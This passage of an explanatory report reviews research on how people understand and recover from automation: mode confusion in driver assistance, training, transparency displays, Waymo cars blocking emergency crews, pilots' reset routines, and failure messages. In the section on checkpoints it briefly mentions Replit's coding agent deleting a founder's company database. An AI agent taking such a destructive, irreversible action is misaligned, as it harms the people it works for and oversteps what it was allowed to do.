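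Other research is more favorable to displays. In their review of 22 studies, Mohammad and colleagues cite three that link clear displays, especially ones that use more than one sense, to better mental models, although they rate the effect only as "likely". Mohammad, Kim and colleagues describe the experimental results as mixed, except for the consistent finding that poor interfaces make mode confusion worse.

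These results are compatible if hidden modes and mistaken beliefs cause different errors, as with the heating controller. A clear display does little to help a driver who sees that partial automation is on and believes this means the car is in charge. Tesla's Autopilot, a partial automation system, shows a message telling drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. In one survey cited in the Department for Transport's review, around 20% of respondents still said that drivers could take their hands off the wheel, although the sample included people who did not own a Tesla and may never have seen the message.

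Another option is to have fewer modes. Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson draw this lesson from the Gothenburg drives. They blame preconceptions less than the need for one person to operate several modes within a single system, which they see as a basic limitation. They cite a study by Feldhütter and colleagues in which drivers made more mode errors when the car alternated between partial and conditional automation than when it offered only partial automation. A maker who leaves out a mode gives up a feature that customers may want, but drivers have one less distinction to learn.

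### Training and whether it changes driving

Most drivers learn by trial and error, which teaches them only part of what they need. *When It Comes to New Vehicle Technology, Practice Doesn’t Make Perfect* (2022), a report from the American motoring organisation AAA, compares owners who had used their cars for six months with drivers whose preparation included a short, intensive hands-on session. The owners' understanding may have improved with use, but they still had gaps that the trained drivers did not. A small group of owners had also become overconfident.

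Training can clearly improve knowledge, but its effect on driving is less certain. *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers’ Understanding* (Zhang, Kim and Brennan, 2025) reports two experiments with 60 drivers each. In the first, all the drivers learned what the systems did, how to switch them on and off, and where they might fail. One group learned only this, another also answered questions and got feedback, and a third also learned about distraction and excessive trust. The second experiment compared training by video with training in a real car, and also compared watching a demonstration with taking part. After training, everyone drove a simulator through situations that the systems could not handle reliably.

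All the types of training improved knowledge. Feedback produced the largest gains, and training in a car taught more than video. But the researchers found no evidence that any type significantly improved decisions about switching the systems off when they were unreliable. Some groups reacted faster or steered better in particular comparisons, but not consistently.

These experiments could not show whether trained people drive better than untrained people, because every group received some training and the drivers used the simulator only afterwards. They compared different kinds of training in groups of about 15 to 20, which could miss a moderate difference. Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson cite three earlier studies in which trained drivers made fewer mode-related errors than untrained ones. AAA has also reported that drivers who received detailed training paid more attention to driving at first.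 Training probably helps with some errors, but a good score on a knowledge test poorly predicts what a driver will do when the system reaches its limits.

Training also has to reach drivers, and nobody can make new car owners attend a course. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2026) and Virginia Tech's transportation institute tested whether drivers would choose to use training materials. They recruited 61 people with little or no experience of partial automation, supposedly to try out a new electric car. The participants drove a disguised Ford on a 107-mile round trip, mostly on an interstate highway, and were told to use its partial automation whenever it was safe. The researchers mentioned the training materials but did not tell anyone to use them.

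Every driver had a three-page flip-book on the passenger seat. Half also had a video of about three minutes that played only while the car was parked. The other half had interactive training, which offered six short spoken lessons during quiet stretches of road and let the driver accept or postpone each one. In questionnaires afterwards, 87.1% of those offered the interactive training said they had used it, compared with 63.3% for the video and 55.7% for the flip-book. According to the car's recordings, 74% of the interactive group listened to all six lessons.

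These figures are high for voluntary training, but the setting encouraged it. The drivers were taking part in a paid study, in an unfamiliar car, and had to use a system they did not know. The interactive training also prompted drivers repeatedly, whereas those in the video group had to start the video themselves. That difference could explain much of the gap between the groups, and it suggests that an invitation at a convenient moment matters as much as the format. Some form of training, including the flip-book, was used by 93.5% of the interactive group and 83.3% of the video group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

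Drivers with the interactive training used partial automation for 73.9% of the outward trip, compared with 55.3% for the video group. The difference on the return trip was smaller and not significant. Using automation more does not necessarily make driving safer, and *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (Greatbatch, Young and colleagues, 2025), a summary of the project, states that the project did not examine whether the training was effective. It adds that a commercial version of the training would have to choose safe moments on any road, whereas the researchers could choose them along a fixed route.

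### Names and expectations

Drivers start forming expectations before they see a display or receive a lesson. One person in the Gothenburg study expected conditional automation to work well in the city because they had read about it, although the briefing had said it worked only on certain highways. Novakazi and colleagues found that such ideas often came from reports about unrelated systems. This limits what one company can achieve by choosing a modest name for its system, since its customers also see its competitors' advertising.

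System names appear to affect how drivers understand the systems. Novakazi and colleagues cite work by Singer and colleagues (2024) in which branding and training materials influenced drivers' mental models of a partial automation system. In the American ownership survey, drivers who were right about their car's equipment but unsure of their answer were especially likely to say that the names were confusing. Mohammad, Calvert and Hagenzieker suggest that names such as "Smart Cruise" and "Intelligent Cruise" make it harder to tell adaptive cruise control from ordinary cruise control, although they could not test this with their data.

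It is harder to say how many errors a better name would prevent. In the Autopilot survey, only 9% of more than 700 respondents knew that the system could not accurately detect pedestrians at night. The name "Autopilot" may encourage people to expect more, but they would not have learned about this limit from a plainer name either. People who would never open a tutorial still see the name, so a plainer one is an easy way to avoid one false belief, that the car drives itself. Drivers still cannot tell from the name what the system's limits are or which mode is active.

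The Department for Transport's review of 59 studies concludes that drivers have a limited understanding of their responsibilities and of what the systems can do. In two of the studies, people who owned cars with partial automation knew no more about it than people who did not. The review recommends clearer interfaces, signals that combine sight, sound and touch, monitoring of the driver's attention, better education and more accurate marketing. These are mostly proposals from the studies, and the review calls for further research to evaluate them. Only one of the studies took place in the United Kingdom.

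The review also warns policymakers against relying too heavily on this evidence for the next generation of driver assistance. Some of these systems can begin a manoeuvre, such as a lane change, without input from the driver, who remains fully responsible for it. The driver has to understand the manoeuvre after it has started and decide whether to stop it.

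## How much a system should show of its state, reasons and plans

When a car begins to change lanes by itself, the driver may know which mode is on but not why the car is moving over or whether it has detected the motorcycle behind it. A display could show these things, but each addition gives the driver more to read. Much of the research on this tradeoff comes from the military, where one person may direct several unmanned vehicles at once.

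### Three levels

The best-known framework comes from *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army report (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014). The framework builds on a theory of situation awareness, in which people perceive the elements of a situation, understand what they mean together and project what will happen next. It sorts what a display can show into three matching levels. Level 1 covers the system's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes. Level 2 gives the reasons for those actions, including the constraints on them. Level 3 gives the predicted outcome, with the chance of success and any uncertainty.

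Suppose roadworks force a delivery robot off its usual route. The customer's phone could show this:

| Level | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | State, goal and proposed action | Delivering to 14 Mill Lane. Now on Station Road, about to turn left into Park Road. |
| 2 | Reasons and constraints | The pavement ahead is closed. The short cut has steps, which this robot cannot climb. |
| 3 | Predicted outcome and uncertainty | Arriving between 4.20 and 4.35, depending on the wait at the crossing. |

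The left turn belongs to level 1 even though it has not happened yet, because it is an action the robot proposes. Level 3 covers where that action will lead. Designers easily confuse the two. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, found that displays based on the model put similar content at different levels, even when the displays came from the laboratory that had proposed the model. "Level 2" may therefore mean different things in different experiments.

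Chen and colleagues do not claim that every display needs all three levels. An operator in a hurry may be able to decide from the proposed action and its likely outcome, without seeing the reasons. They expected more information to mean more work for the operator, unless the display also reduced the thinking required, for example by calculating the chance of success. They did not expect more information always to increase trust, since a person who sees more of an unreliable system ought to trust it less.

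### Judging a system's advice

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) asked people to act as the operator of a mixed fleet of unmanned vehicles and decide whether to use a software agent's plans for defending a base. The display showed the basic plan, the plan with the agent's reasoning, or the plan with reasoning, projections and uncertainty. People judged the plans more accurately when the display showed more, without taking longer or reporting a higher workload. Trust and usability ratings also rose, although Skraaning and colleagues note that the effect on trust appeared only in particular blocks of the data.

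Operators do not always make better decisions with the displays they rate more highly. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) evaluated a similar interface and found that performance rose when the display showed uncertainty, but usability appeared to fall. If a company lets customers pick the display they like best, they could choose the one that helps them less.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports a later experiment in which 131 undergraduates chose between two vehicles for each of 200 missions, with at most 25 seconds per choice. A program recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75% of the time. For half the missions, the display showed only how much weight the program gave to travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery. For the other half, the display also had bar charts of the scores the program had calculated, with a symbol for each factor it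 had taken into account, such as rain. With the fuller display, students made more accurate choices, reached correct ones faster and reported a lower workload.

However, the whole improvement came from accepting good advice more often. Students rejected bad advice no more often than before, and they became more inclined to agree with the program in general. The fuller display did contain evidence of each mistake. For instance, when the program failed to account for rain, the rain symbol was missing from the chart. But students had to compare the chart with the map to notice this.

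About half the students also saw a label describing the program as "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they had learned meant 90% or 60%. The labels brought no overall benefit. The "somewhat" label gave students a reason to doubt the program's advice but didn't help them find the mistakes in it. They rejected more of the bad advice, but also more of the good advice, and took longer to decide.

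Results from other experiments conflict on whether transparency helps people reject bad advice. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments and reports three in which people became better both at accepting correct proposals and at rejecting incorrect ones. But the 2024 paper cites work by Bhaskara and colleagues in which a fuller display made people worse at rejecting bad advice. It also cites an experiment by Gegoff and colleagues that may partly explain the conflict. More transparency helped participants reject bad advice when they knew beforehand that the program was less reliable, but not when they knew it was highly reliable. People seem to look for mistakes in a system's reasoning mainly when they expect to find some. This is a problem for household products, because owners of a machine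 that is nearly always right have little cause to study its reasoning.

The recommendation itself may also discourage checking. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) used a similar vehicle task but varied the amount of information separately from the recommendation. Recommendations made decisions faster and more accurate, but they made participants worse at telling whether the system's information was correct. Extra information sped up decisions. It also raised trust even without a recommendation, but it significantly improved accuracy only when a recommendation came with it.

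### Supervising a nuclear plant

Power station operators have to watch a process as well as judge proposals. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear simulator. The first two concerned small automatic devices throughout the plant, such as controllers and the interlocks that block unsafe actions. The more transparent displays showed each device's activity beside the equipment it acted on, and the system also announced some of its activity aloud.

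Van de Merwe and colleagues reported that these crews responded faster to upsets, noticed more deviations, achieved more of their goals and found the work less complex. In the second experiment, crews also rated their own awareness higher when the spoken messages covered both what had failed and why, but not when they covered only what had failed.

In the third experiment, a program started up the cold plant by carrying out the crew's usual procedures itself. Some crews had extra screens showing which step the program was on, what it had done, what it would do next and any alerts. The other crews had to work this out from the plant's own readings. Both groups did equally well at reaching their goals and reported the same workload, but the crews with the extra screens noticed fewer deviations in the plant.

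Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that these crews had trouble monitoring the program and the plant together, and that the separate screens drew their attention away. Skraaning and Jamieson advise against assuming that transparency helps with automation that behaves like an independent agent. The experiments don't show which explanation is right, because the third one changed both the kind of automation and where the information appeared. If the separate screens caused the problem, a designer could fix it by moving the information next to the equipment.

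### When more information costs time

The 17 experiments in the review reported fewer drawbacks than Chen and colleagues had predicted. Only two found a higher workload, and the results depended partly on the task.

| Task | Studies | Performance | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject a proposal | 6 | Mostly better judgement; mixed effects on speed | No change found |
| Supervise and step in | 5 | Mostly better, except in the third nuclear experiment | Lower in three studies, higher in one |
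| Only watch | 6 | Measured in one study, with no clear benefit | Mixed |

The supervision study with the higher workload used a robot that described its actions in text. In one condition it reported, for example, "I see an obstacle on the right, so I am turning left". In another it added that it was doing so to avoid a collision. The longer messages did not improve awareness, probably because most people could guess why a robot would steer around an obstacle. The researchers thought participants had counted the extra reading as physical effort.

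The bar charts in the 2024 experiment had the opposite effect, probably because they spared students mental arithmetic. Extra information seems to save people time when it replaces work they already have to do, and to slow them down when it repeats the obvious or requires them to attend to another screen. This also explains why the number of levels on a display doesn't reliably indicate how useful it is.

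Attempts to calculate an average effect have reached different conclusions. The 2024 paper cites reviews that link transparency with more accurate use of automation without increasing time or workload, including Sargent and colleagues' meta-analysis of 81 studies. Rajabiyazdi (2023), in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, found 46 eligible experiments but concluded that there was little evidence for transparency as a general principle. In one analysis that combined ten comparable studies, Rajabiyazdi could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average.

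Transparency may still have an effect despite this second result, which rests on only ten studies. Many others reported their data too poorly to include. Rajabiyazdi had also not yet checked the quality of the studies or whether researchers had left disappointing results unpublished, which would make the published effects look too large. An average is also of limited use to a designer, because some displays do arithmetic for the operator while others give the operator more to read. In Rajabiyazdi's own experiment, 24 chemical engineering students estimated the condition of hydraulic parts with help from a machine-learning program. Showing them the program's decision rules, the weight it gave to each measurement, or both had no detectable benefit.

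Some automation works best when people hardly notice it. Skraaning and colleagues give the example of electronic stability control, which silently corrects a car's loss of grip and saves thousands of lives a year. They contrast it with software on the Boeing 737 MAX that silently pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated too steep a climb. Boeing left the software out of the pilots' manual and transition training. In two fatal accidents the sensor was faulty, and the pilots struggled to counter a system they could not see or understand. A designer can reasonably hide a function that nobody will ever need to correct, but Boeing was wrong to treat this software as one.

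### From trained participants to untrained people

This research seems to apply well to untrained people, because 12 of the 17 experiments in the review used participants who were not experts in the task, typically students or local residents. Trained professionals benefit too. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 34 professional navigators interpreted displays from an automatic system for avoiding collisions and groundings. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the dissertation that includes this work, reports effects on awareness and task performance but not on workload.

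Participants who are not experts may still be trained. The undergraduates in the 2024 experiment watched a 20-minute presentation, practised 20 missions without the program and watched another presentation about each display. They knew that the program could be wrong, received feedback after every mission and had no other tasks. A customer waiting for a parcel has had none of this preparation and may only glance at the screen. In Rajabiyazdi's analysis of ten studies, only one involved participants with basic skills. The review by van de Merwe and colleagues covered only safety-critical work, which excluded research on care robots, for example.

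Even a little preparation can help users. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) found that participants in a simulated task of avoiding collisions at sea followed a decision aid's advice more and performed better when they had been told beforehand which features of the situation it used. Designers can't assume that users of a product have read such instructions, so they may need to show the same information on the display when users need it.

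Some designs that suit trained operators would probably fail with untrained people. Chen and colleagues describe a map on which larger icons mark the vehicles that will arrive soonest and faded icons mark those unsuited to the task. An operator who knows these symbols can compare a whole fleet at a glance, but a passer-by might think a faded icon meant the vehicle was switched off.

Probabilities are difficult even for educated people. A rise from 95% to 99% looks small, but it cuts the chance of failure from one in 20 to one in 100. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest alternatives such as ranges, and they recommend special training in reading predictions. Householders will not get this training, but they can understand a range such as "between 4.20 and 4.35" without it.

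### What to show by default and what to offer on request

None of these experiments tested a finished household product on first-time users, so any recommendation for them is partly inference. For a machine that does a routine job, the default display can be short. It should show what the machine is doing, what it will do next and whether the person has to act. It should also include a predicted outcome if people will plan around it, as they do with a delivery time.

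A system should show its reasons when it does something people are unlikely to expect. It usually cannot detect surprise, but a designer can list in advance the events likely to cause it, such as an unplanned stop, a change of route, a refused command or any change of mode that nobody has just requested. During normal operation, the robot's customer does not need to know why it turned left. The map of rejected routes, the calculations and the record of past actions can stay behind a button for the few people who want them.

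A person who has to accept or reject advice needs more information. The main reasons should appear beside the advice, because the experiments found the clearest improvements in judgement for this task. They should be visible by default, because people who do not suspect that anything is wrong would not look for hidden reasons. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) examined the alternative of letting people choose how much they see.

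How a reason is worded affects whether anybody can catch a mistake in it. A missing rain symbol is easy to overlook, but a customer who reads that the pavement on Station Road is closed can look out of the window and see people walking along it. The heating controller in the cold house could show the message "Away since 21.40, when Sam's phone left. Heating returns to 20 degrees when the phone comes back." These two sentences cover all three levels. A parent who reads them at six in the morning can tell that the controller has treated the house as empty, and that the heating will stay off until Sam gets home unless somebody changes the setting.

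## Stopping, undoing and taking over before the cause is known

The family in the cold house could plug in a heater straight away, because it warms a room whatever the reason the heating is off. Many first steps in recovery also work for several possible causes, so a person can take them before finding the actual cause.

Restarting a machine before the cause of a fault is known can erase evidence of what went wrong. A designer can reduce this loss by having the machine save a record before it restarts. The fault may also come back, even if it disappears after the restart.

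### From detecting trouble to getting help

Ideally, a system detects a problem, stops safely, signals to people nearby that it has stopped, and then offers at least one way to continue.

| Step | What the person must know | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting trouble | How to stop the system themselves | The system notices nothing and carries on |
| Safe stop | Whether the system can stay where it is | It blocks something, or people need it running |
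| Signalling the stop | Whether it might start again by itself | The signal looks like the one for a normal pause |
| Retry | Whether the first attempt had any effect | It fails again, or does the job twice |
| Undo | How far back it goes and what it leaves out | The action had effects outside the system |
| Manual control | How to take over and do the job by hand | The controls are locked, or the person lacks the skill |
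| Remote help | Whom to call and how to identify the machine | Nobody answers, or the connection is down |

Retrying can do harm, though it looks like the safest of these options. A customer who presses "pay" again on a frozen web page may pay twice. Programmers can prevent this by giving each payment its own number, so that the bank ignores a second request with the same number. The customer can then safely press the button again without knowing why the page froze.

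### Robots that wait, back up and ask for a push

*In-the-Wild Failures in a Long-Term HRI Deployment*, by Del Duchetto, Kucukyilmaz and Hanheide, describes the fixed sequence of recoveries used by the STRANDS project's mobile robots, which ran for long periods in everyday environments. When a robot could not get through, it first waited, cleared its map of nearby obstacles and tried again, which is enough if the obstacle was a person who has since walked on. If that failed, the robot reversed its last few seconds of movement to return to an earlier position. As a last resort, it asked anybody nearby, aloud and on its screen, to push it to a free area.

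None of this requires the robot to identify why it is stuck, and it requests help from people only after its own attempts have failed. About a third of all failures in STRANDS needed human help.

Del Duchetto and colleagues also report how often people helped a later robot, Lindsey, from January 2019 to October 2022. Lindsey guides visitors around a museum in Lincoln.

| Failure | Cases | What Lindsey asked visitors to do | Visitors helped | Problem solved |
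|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bumper detected a collision | 3,525 | Give it a slight push | 91% | 91% |
| Stuck near an obstacle | 1,631 | Drag it clear | 67% | 43% |
| Emergency button pressed | 340 | Release the button | 49% | 49% |
| Lost track of its position | 121 | Fetch staff to return it to its charger | 32% | 6% |
| Inside a closed-off area | 44 | Fetch staff to push it out | 34% | 0% |

Visitors solved 72% of these problems overall, but collisions account for most of that success, and the figure without them is 41%. The push after a collision signalled to the robot that it could carry on. It was not really a repair, since software could have released the motors. The researchers counted a collision as solved as soon as the robot could move, whereas a robot stuck near an obstacle also had to reach its destination.

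Del Duchetto and colleagues suggest that people help more when the request is easy to understand and takes little effort. This fits the poor results when visitors had to find a member of staff. But people released a button less than half the time, even though that is easy too. Perhaps whoever had pressed it wanted the robot to stay where it was.

### Driverless cars in the way of emergency crews

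A museum robot can safely stand still all afternoon, but a boiler that shuts down in a hard frost may let the pipes freeze, and a patient whose insulin pump stops can become seriously ill within hours. A safer fallback for a boiler or pump is a simpler service, such as a fixed low temperature or a preset steady dose. The danger of stopping a car depends on where it stops and who else needs the road.

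On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, more than 1,500 driverless taxis run by Waymo stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. At least three directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases.

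Stopping may be reasonable for a single car that can't work out how to proceed, but here the stops overwhelmed the people meant to help. Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that a surge in requests from its cars had delayed remote assistance and answers on its hotline for emergency crews. City staff called that hotline 31 times and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call, The Voice of San Francisco reports. In March, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide for more than 3,000 cars, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). If the number was similar in December, there were over 20 stalled cars for each agent. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that the cars could not have received any remote assistance if the blackout had also cut off wireless communications.

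Other incidents involved a single car. Early on 1 March 2026, a Waymo attempting a U-turn near a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, stopped sideways across the road in front of an ambulance. In late May, another partly blocked the route of fire engines heading to a burning apartment building in Dallas, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). DeLatte's *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* (2026) describes body-camera video, probably of the same event, in which a deputy constable has to drive an empty Waymo out of the way.

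On 8 July the US road safety agency, NHTSA (2026), wrote to the developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency crews. It said that cars had blocked ambulances and firefighters, driven straight into emergency scenes, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency rejected the defence that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". Its letter does not name any company or incident.

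A better way of stopping would help when cars block ambulances, but not when a car hasn't detected the emergency. For those cases, San Francisco officials expect Waymo to obey geofences, electronic boundaries that keep cars out of an area. A geofence works even if the car can't recognise a flare, as long as someone draws it in time.

Waymo declined to comment on the letter, according to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026). At the March hearing it had apologised for the blackout and agreed that cities relied too much on emergency crews to remove its cars. It said it had adjusted its driving software, given hotline staff more training and set up a system for deciding which problems to handle first. It would not say how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have enough staff to respond faster. Markey (2026), a US senator, reports that seven other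 companies he questioned refused to disclose how often remote operators step in.

### What a firefighter can do at the car

Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025) gives crews instructions for its Jaguar cars. Remote staff normally advise the car's software and do not steer the car, so someone at the scene may have to drive it.

| What the crew wants | At the car, without Waymo | With Waymo's remote staff |
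|---|---|---|
| Keep it from driving off | Open a door and leave it open, breaking a window if necessary | Staff unlock the doors and confirm that it will stay stopped |
| Get it out of the way | Move it by any suitable means, probably damaging its sensors | Staff authorise manual mode and a crew member drives it |
| Turn it off | Cut the 12-volt cables or disconnect the main battery | Staff authorise manual mode and a crew member presses the power button |

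The gear selector, parking brake and power button do not work until Waymo authorises manual mode, presumably to stop thieves from driving the car away. A firefighter can request authorisation by phoning the hotline, scanning a code on a front side window or pressing a button on the steering wheel. The firefighter then gives a name and agency, and also identifies the car if calling by phone. If the gears change, the car is in manual mode.

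Opening a door is the quickest way to make the car safe, because the car cannot drive itself while a door is open. This protects people working around it but leaves the road blocked. Cutting the 12-volt power makes the car even harder to move, because nobody can then shift it out of Park or release its parking brake. Before disabling the car, a firefighter therefore has to decide whether it needs to be moved.

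The hazard lights don't show whether the car will stay put. They flash when it has pulled over or stood still for a long time, but the guide lists only an open door, a deployed airbag, Park and the parking brake as things that prevent it from driving.

The procedure can work quickly. In Austin, a police officer arrived about 30 seconds into a bystander's video and scanned the code. The officer got into the car about 30 seconds later, and needed nearly another minute to take control and drive it into a parking garage. Waymo says the episode lasted under three minutes. The ambulance had found another route, and police reported no serious consequences. But this officer knew the procedure, and somebody at Waymo answered. Before the officer arrived, one bystander had pleaded with the car to move and another had suggested getting in, which would not have let them drive it without Waymo's authorisation.

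Waymo says it has trained more than 35,000 emergency workers in person, at over 150 agencies. The training should help crews remember the code and the open door, but it cannot shorten the wait for an answer. Waymo also publishes a separate guide for its newer vehicle, the Ojai, so crews may have to recognise the model to know which instructions apply.

### What has changed since the letter

In June, Waymo began a software update as part of a recall over freeway construction zones. The recall report filed with NHTSA (2026) says the update also improves the response to emergency vehicles, but only where the car detects that it may be in such a zone. By July, Texas was also introducing rules that require licences and emergency response plans, as EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports.

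The clearest change since then is a new California rule that penalizes companies whose vehicles block crews for more than 30 minutes, reported in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026). The penalties give companies a reason to answer the phone in a blackout. The rule would not have covered the three-minute stop in Austin, though even that delay can matter a great deal to someone who is bleeding. At the federal level, NHTSA has started work on performance standards and new safety guidance, according to *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the press release that accompanied the letter.

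Self-driving cars still fail to recognise emergency scenes. In November, *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* (Woodard, 2026) described a video from San Francisco in which a Waymo tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. One video cannot show whether such incidents have become rarer, but officials in San Francisco and Austin have told federal regulators that Waymo's behaviour in emergencies had improved but then got worse, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse*.

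### How pilots make themselves pause

An aircraft in flight cannot stop and wait for help, so pilots have to create a pause for themselves. Some learn a routine called the Reset Method for the moments after a startle, such as a lightning strike, or a surprise. Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues, in *Airline Pilots' Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise Management Method*, list its five steps:

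1. Announce a "reset".
2. Press back into the seat, to avoid fixating on one thing.
3. Breathe in from the abdomen and out slowly.
4. Tense and relax the shoulders and arms.
5. Check how the other pilot is.

The crew then call out everything they observe before drawing conclusions. Like the robot's retry, this does not require knowing the cause, and it makes a hasty wrong diagnosis less likely.

Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery from startle and surprise*, surveyed 239 airline pilots who use the method at work. Overall, the pilots felt that it reduced stress and left them better prepared mentally. One reason they gave for not using it was the urge to act quickly, and some found it hard to fit into urgent procedures such as emergency landings. The paper calls this the "startle paradox", because the method is hardest to apply when it would help most, and recommends a shorter,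 simpler version.

These are pilots' opinions of a method they had been taught, so they cannot show that it prevents mistakes. Simulator experiments have found that pilots make better decisions with the method, but pilots in a simulator expect something to go wrong. The method also may not suit automation surprises. The ten pilots interviewed in the earlier study saw no real benefit in using it for them, and one said that in most cases crews are fully aware and "just expected something else". A follow-up survey found no significant difference between startle and surprise.

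Untrained people could probably use two parts of the routine, breathing out slowly and saying what they see before guessing at the cause. A patient with a faulty insulin pump might not think to do either, but a helpline operator could ask the patient to read out the display. The operator could also check how the patient is coping, a step the interviewed pilots considered especially valuable. Announcing a "reset" means nothing to somebody who has never heard the term, and even trained pilots rarely did the muscle exercise.

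All this is inferred from pilots, and the startle paradox is likely to be worse for people who have never practised. Where a machine can stop safely, it makes more sense for the machine to provide the pause by holding still before prompting the person for a decision. If it is moving towards somebody, the person should press the stop button before starting the breathing. Vlaskamp and colleagues similarly suggest that pilots could use the method after an urgent manoeuvre.

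### Checkpoints and rollback for AI agents

Stopping an AI agent is usually safe, but it does not undo what the agent has already done. After Replit's coding agent deleted a founder's company database, a stop button could not bring the data back. A person in that situation needs a checkpoint (a saved copy of the system's state at a known moment) and a rollback, which restores that state.

Suppose somebody asks an agent to tidy a folder of 300 documents. The software saves a copy of the folder, and the agent then renames and merges files until the user notices that it has combined two contracts into one. Rolling back restores both contracts, whether the agent misread the request or had a faulty tool. To choose an early enough checkpoint, the user needs to know when the problem began, but not why. They also need to know what else they will lose, because a rollback to Monday morning removes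 good work from Monday afternoon, including a colleague's if the folder is shared.

A checkpoint covers only what the software copied. If the software tracks the changes an agent makes in a text editor, it may miss files the agent deletes with a typed command, or changes to a database on another computer. The copies also need to be stored where the agent cannot delete them. A button labelled "undo everything" would mislead users in any of these cases. A more specific label, such as "restore the 300 files in this folder", lets them see what they will get back.

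Rolling an agent back to a checkpoint cannot undo a message that somebody has read. It can make things worse, because it may erase the agent's record of having sent the message. The agent then resumes from the earlier state, in which the task appears unfinished, and sends the message again. To prevent this, the software has to keep a log of messages and payments that survives a rollback, and the agent has to check that log before acting.

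Once a payment has been made, software can only offset it with another transaction, such as a refund. Database engineers call this a compensating transaction. The other party may refuse or may already have spent the money, and the second transaction does not cancel the consequences of the first, such as an overdraft charge.

It is better to stop an action before it takes effect. Email programs that offer to "undo" sending typically hold the message for a few seconds, so the person is cancelling a message that has not been sent. An agent can allow more time by preparing messages and payments as drafts and asking for approval once, at the end, with the recipient and amount shown. The delay would be unacceptable for an urgent warning, and a person who approves dozens of drafts a day may stop reading them. Approval works best when the agent takes reversible steps without asking and asks only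 about the few that can't be reversed.

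## What a failure explanation should say

Restarting a robot or rolling back an AI agent can get the work going again without anyone learning what went wrong. If the fault comes back, someone has to find its cause, and an untrained person has little to go on except what the machine shows. Often it shows nothing. For example, a person waiting for coffee may find the robot standing in the middle of the kitchen with no explanation.

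Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, tested what a failure explanation should contain. They define it as an explanation given when an action fails unexpectedly and halts the robot's plan. It should let the user understand the cause and help the robot recover. Earlier researchers had mostly tried to explain the plan itself, such as why a robot chose one sequence of actions over another.

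This definition leaves out many automation surprises because it requires the system to detect that an action has failed. The heating controller in away mode completed every action correctly while the family got cold, so it would have had no failure to explain.

### Building the message from its parts

Suppose a robot has to carry the milk from the dining table to the kitchen counter, but a cereal box is hiding the carton. A failure message can include the action that failed, the last action the robot completed (the history) and the relevant facts about the surroundings (the context). Das and colleagues tested four combinations of these parts against giving no message.

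| Parts included | Example |
|---|---|
| None | No message |
| Failed action | "I could not find the milk." |
| Failed action and history | "I finished scanning the table but could not find the milk." |
| Failed action and context | "I could not find the milk because something is hiding it." |
| Failed action, history and context | "I finished scanning the table but could not find the milk because something is hiding it." |

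The history helps the operator rule out causes, because a robot that has finished scanning the table must have reached it. The context suggests a fix, which is to move the cereal box.

The researchers recruited 80 people online to watch a simulated robot doing this task. Its failures had six possible causes. Some were visible, such as a missing object, and others were not, such as a fault in the software that controls the robot's movement. Each person first watched six failures without explanation and tried to identify the cause of each and a solution. They then watched 12 more with one kind of message, or with none. Ten people got everything right in the first stage, so the researchers excluded them because they were probably not novices. This left 70 people in five groups of 13 to 15.

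Messages with context helped people identify causes significantly more than messages without it. The full message, with context and history, worked best. It helped with both visible and hidden causes, especially hidden ones.

Context had less effect on how well people chose a solution. People whose messages included context improved more than people who got no explanation, but the overall effect of context was not quite statistically significant. One likely reason for the weaker effect is that a message with context names the cause, so people can identify it partly by reading the message, but they still have to work out what to do about it.

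The evidence for including history is weaker than the evidence for including context. People whose messages included history identified causes better than people who got no message, but about half of them also received context. The paper does not report that the full message significantly outperformed context alone. But everyone in the experiment had just watched the actions that led up to the failure, so the history added little to what they had seen. History may be more useful to someone who comes home to a robot that stopped an hour ago.

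The groups were small, and nobody had to repair anything. Each simulated failure had one cause, from a list the researchers had drawn up in advance. Real failures can have several causes, as in the crash of flight 1951, or a cause that no designer thought of.

### Confidence without understanding

Robb, Liu and Hastie (2023), in *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, ran a larger test of the same message parts, using a simulated robot that inspects a gas station for a remote operator. They analysed responses from 238 members of the public. For each of five failures, participants watched a video, chose a cause from a list and rated their confidence, then answered again after reading the robot's explanation. A control group read only a restatement of the robot's goal.

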